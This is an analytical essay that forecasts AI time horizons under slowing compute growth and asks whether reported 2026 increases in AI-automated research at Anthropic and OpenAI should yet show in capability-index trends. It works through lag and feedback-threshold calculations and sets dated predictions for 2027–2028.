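*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, considers a milder case in which compute keeps growing but more slowly. It forecasts the *time horizon* of AI, the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes with a given reliability. In the main version, compute is the only input to research, which deliberately rules out a loop driven by AI labour. The growth equation is

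growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

The factor 0.454 comes from two families of models that developers trained at several sizes with the same methods. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

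They mention in a footnote that there must be some delay between obtaining compute and deploying a better model, but leave it out. A lag would split the slowdown into stages. For the first few months nothing would change, because new models would come from training runs already under way. Smaller training runs would then reduce growth, while methods from the earlier, faster-growing experiments continued to arrive. At this stage, with their value of 0.95 for r, the time horizon would grow at about 74 per cent of its old rate. The rate would approach 50 per cent only later, after the gradual response.

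The lag would also bring the forecast dates forward. If growth halved one year later than assumed in the model, the time horizon would gain an extra half-year of progress at the old rate. That much progress takes a full year at the new rate, so every later milestone would arrive a year earlier than forecast. This correction is modest compared with a delay of four to seven years.

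## Whether an acceleration would show in the data yet

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that AI was doing a rapidly growing share of their research. If research effort rose as much as those figures suggest, efficiency and capability benchmark scores should also grow faster. So far the main public index shows no clear break in its trend. Either the extra effort contributes less than it appears to, or it is too recent to have affected a released model.

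### The effort figures

Anthropic's figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, the second highest, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. One level below, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of the work is at these two levels, and none is fully autonomous.

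Claude produced the ratings itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

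The number of tasks above a threshold can also jump even when the underlying change is gradual. If Claude could do 45 per cent of a typical task in February and 60 per cent in August, many tasks would move from one level to the next at about the same time.

If the 26 per cent of tasks that Claude leads took no human time and all others took as long as before, each researcher could do 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much research. If the 64 per cent of tasks one level down also took half as long as before, each could do 2.4 times as much. But labour is only part of research effort. If it has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, these gains raise total effort by 11 and 34 per cent, both well short of a doubling.

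*GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI's launch announcement of 9 July 2026, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold over six months. It does not give the share itself, but the share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. OpenAI adds that such adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the running time of AI agents with human working time. Until June, agents ran for less total time than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But an agent's day is not equivalent to a researcher's. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output.

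A little evidence comes from outside the laboratories. Epoch AI examined contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found that collaborators merged very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later.

| Measure | Who measured it | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
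| Share of research compute for internal coding by AI | OpenAI | At most 1%, around January 2026 | 100 times as high, July 2026 |
| Agent running time relative to human working time | OpenAI | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |
| Working days with very-high-effort Codex code | Epoch AI | About 2%, second quarter of 2025 | About 8%, second quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's flagship on Epoch AI's capability index | Epoch AI | 162, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 166, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

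Most of the rise in effort was therefore only a few months old when Astra came out on 3 September.

### The output figures

Two releases are too few to show a trend. OpenAI's Sol and Astra came out eight weeks apart, and the later model scored four points higher in the September reading of Epoch AI's capability index. That gain is equivalent to 26 points a year, but an error of one point in either score would change the rate by more than six points a year.

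The values that Cunningham and colleagues use imply a slower trend. The index rises by about 6.5 points when the logarithm of training compute rises by 1, and they assume efficiency has the same effect. With compute growing four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year. Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which was out by early July 2026, so they gained about 12 points a year, or somewhat more. The calculations below use a round 15 points a year.

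Anthropic's own version of the index rose more steeply than Epoch AI's in spring 2026. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up around the release of Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86-fold to 4.28-fold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why the two versions differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's version most closely, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. That is reasonable, but coding scores could also rise because laboratories are training harder for coding.

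Epoch AI's separate scores also show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Astra leads in mathematics with a record 170 but trails Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

### Who thinks progress has quickened

Both companies say that AI is speeding up their research. OpenAI says its findings are consistent with a broad internal impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", though it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures. Anthropic wrote that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both urged a slower pace of development that month.

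Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up is more modest than one might infer from its automation figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The estimate compares actual research with a guess about research without AI, so it cannot be checked against a benchmark trend.

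Surveys have not settled the matter. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, for reasons including the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. But METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. Weak survey evidence is therefore no reason to rule out an acceleration.

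Some experimental evidence supports those who doubt that the underlying rate has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from July 2026 of agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. If most AI research works like this, running more agents will soon add little. However, this evidence comes from one task, and the curve for agents comes from a single run.

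### When a doubling would become visible

Suppose that research productivity doubled on 1 July 2026, so the same people and chips did twice as much effective research. Assume that r is 1, with λ and β both 0.5, and that efficiency was tripling each year before the change. Once the pipeline lag has passed, efficiency growth jumps by 41 per cent, then gradually falls back.

Efficiency eventually reaches twice its old path. On the capability index, this is a gain of 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points in total, which is less than four months of ordinary progress. After t years of gains, the index is above its old trend by

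(6.5/β) × ln[1 + (2^λ − 1) × (1 − e^(−λgt))]

points, where g is 1.1, the growth rate of effort apart from the doubling. This leaves out any further research that the improved models do.

The size of the noise in the index has to be assumed. The three models in the September reading are two points apart, so a strong model that comes out a little early or late can move the record by about that much. The table therefore counts the doubling as visible when the index is two points above its old trend. This threshold is optimistic because it treats the old trend as known exactly.

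| Pipeline lag | First gains | Points above trend, end of 2026 | Points above trend, end of 2027 | Visible if λ = β = 0.5 | Visible if λ = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | October 2026 | 0.7 | 2.4 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
| 6 months | January 2027 | 0 | 2.1 | December 2027 | May 2027 |
| 12 months | July 2027 | 0 | 1.2 | June 2028 | November 2027 |

(The columns in points use λ = β = 0.5.)

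With any of these lags, the September 2026 reading could not contain any effect of the doubling. Most of the wait comes from the gradual response. With a three-month lag and the exponents at 0.5, it accounts for 11 of the 14 months before the gain is visible. The wait is very sensitive to the noise. The gradual response would take just under 5 months instead of 11 if one point were enough to see the gain, and more than 21 if three points were needed.

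A lasting doubling in the growth rate of efficiency would be much easier to see. It would add about seven points a year to the index, enough to pass the two-point mark in three and a half months. But with λ at 0.5, research effort would have to quadruple to double the growth rate even briefly, and would have to keep growing faster to sustain it.

Faster growth in training compute could produce the same signal. If compute grew 6.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, the index would gain an extra 2.4 points a year with no change in research productivity. An analyst has to estimate and subtract this effect first.

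### A calibration that does not wait for the index

Cunningham and colleagues avoid much of this delay by asking how much a better model raises the productivity of the people who use it. In index points, their three-factor condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (rise in index points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

They use their r of 1 and set the last quantity to 6.5. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle one, so they solve for the value that would meet the condition, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional index point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

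Cunningham and colleagues start their estimate of the actual figure in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic engineers surveyed for the system card of Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, this is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

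Other measures of uplift also fall short. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same range. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but even if all of that counted as extra research, it would give only 13 per cent. The fourfold figure describes engineers' work, not total research effort, so if labour has a weight of one third, the 9 per cent it gives becomes about 3.

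A more serious weakness is that 9 per cent is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have raised productivity by about 15 per cent, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect of each point has been growing, so their result does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

They describe a second way to estimate the middle quantity, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI by an exponent that measures how much model quality matters relative to the number of AI workers. Existing estimates put the exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running AI would need to take up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even devoting all research spending to running AI would fall just short. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI could therefore matter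 a great deal, but only if the share is now large.

### Why the older growth rates go together

Cunningham and colleagues base their r of 1 on an efficiency estimate from 2024 and growth in staff and experimental compute from roughly the same period. They leave out the 2026 surge in coding by AI, partly because it came after the efficiency gains in their estimate.

Including the surge would have made the feedback look much weaker. A 100-fold rise in six months is a growth rate of 9.2 a year. If running AI accounted for 10 per cent of research spending and everything else kept tripling every year, effort would grow at about 1.9 a year. Dividing the older efficiency growth rate of 1.1 by 1.9 would give an r of just under 0.6 and raise the threshold to 27 per cent.

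The threshold is 1/(6.5r), so it depends heavily on r, and the older value of r is still only a rough guide to 2026. The last column below shows how large the productivity gain over the 16 points would have to be to reach the threshold.

| r | Required rise in effort per index point | Required gain over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% | 34-fold |
| 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.2 | 13% | 8-fold |
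| 1.7 | 9% | 4-fold |
| 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

If r were about 1.7, the estimated effect of 9 per cent per index point would make feedback strong enough. That r is not extreme, since the tenfold estimate of yearly efficiency growth gives about 2.1. The finding that feedback is too weak therefore depends on using the threefold estimate. However, if the true effect is 3 per cent per index point, r would have to be about 5, well above nearly all estimates for AI.

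The value of 6.5 is also uncertain because it comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and better methods may affect the index differently than more compute does. In a note for METR, two of the co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What each reading predicts for 2027

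If the feedback is weak, the index should keep rising by about 15 points a year through 2027, after correcting for any change in compute growth. Laboratories may run many more experiments without adopting many more improvements. OpenAI reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but its compute has also grown, so the record alone is weak evidence of more progress.

No one can test the other reading without a stated size and lag. If research effort quadrupled by mid-2026 and λ and β are both 0.5, the index should be 5.2 points above its old trend at the end of 2027 with a three-month lag, 4.6 with a six-month lag and 2.8 with a 12-month lag. An index still within two points of the trend at that point would be strong evidence against a fourfold rise. Anyone who kept the claim would need evidence for a lag of well over a year, a much lower r or a slower gradual response.

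A flat result at the end of 2027 would be weaker evidence against a doubling of effort, which should produce a gap of only 1.2 to 2.4 points by then. June 2028 is a fairer deadline, because a doubling should be visible by then even with a 12-month lag. If effort rose by only 11 to 34 per cent, the range from the simple calculation with Anthropic's index, the gap would never pass two points, and AI would have helped research without visibly changing the trend.

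With a three-month lag, a doubling would put the index only 1.2 points above trend at the end of March 2027. If the gap were already four points by then, more compute or some other cause would be a more likely explanation than a doubling. The gap should level off after a single boost but keep widening if the feedback sustains itself.

The pauses of 2026 justify only a short extension of these deadlines. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of that computing power went to other models, so a lot of the work probably moved to them. Shelved models are a bigger problem, which laboratories could solve by publishing index scores for them.

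If large gains are coming, more methods should be passing larger tests and entering training recipes by early 2027, months before the finished models appear. If a laboratory finds no such increase in its own records, it could not reasonably attribute a flat index later that year to the pipeline lag.
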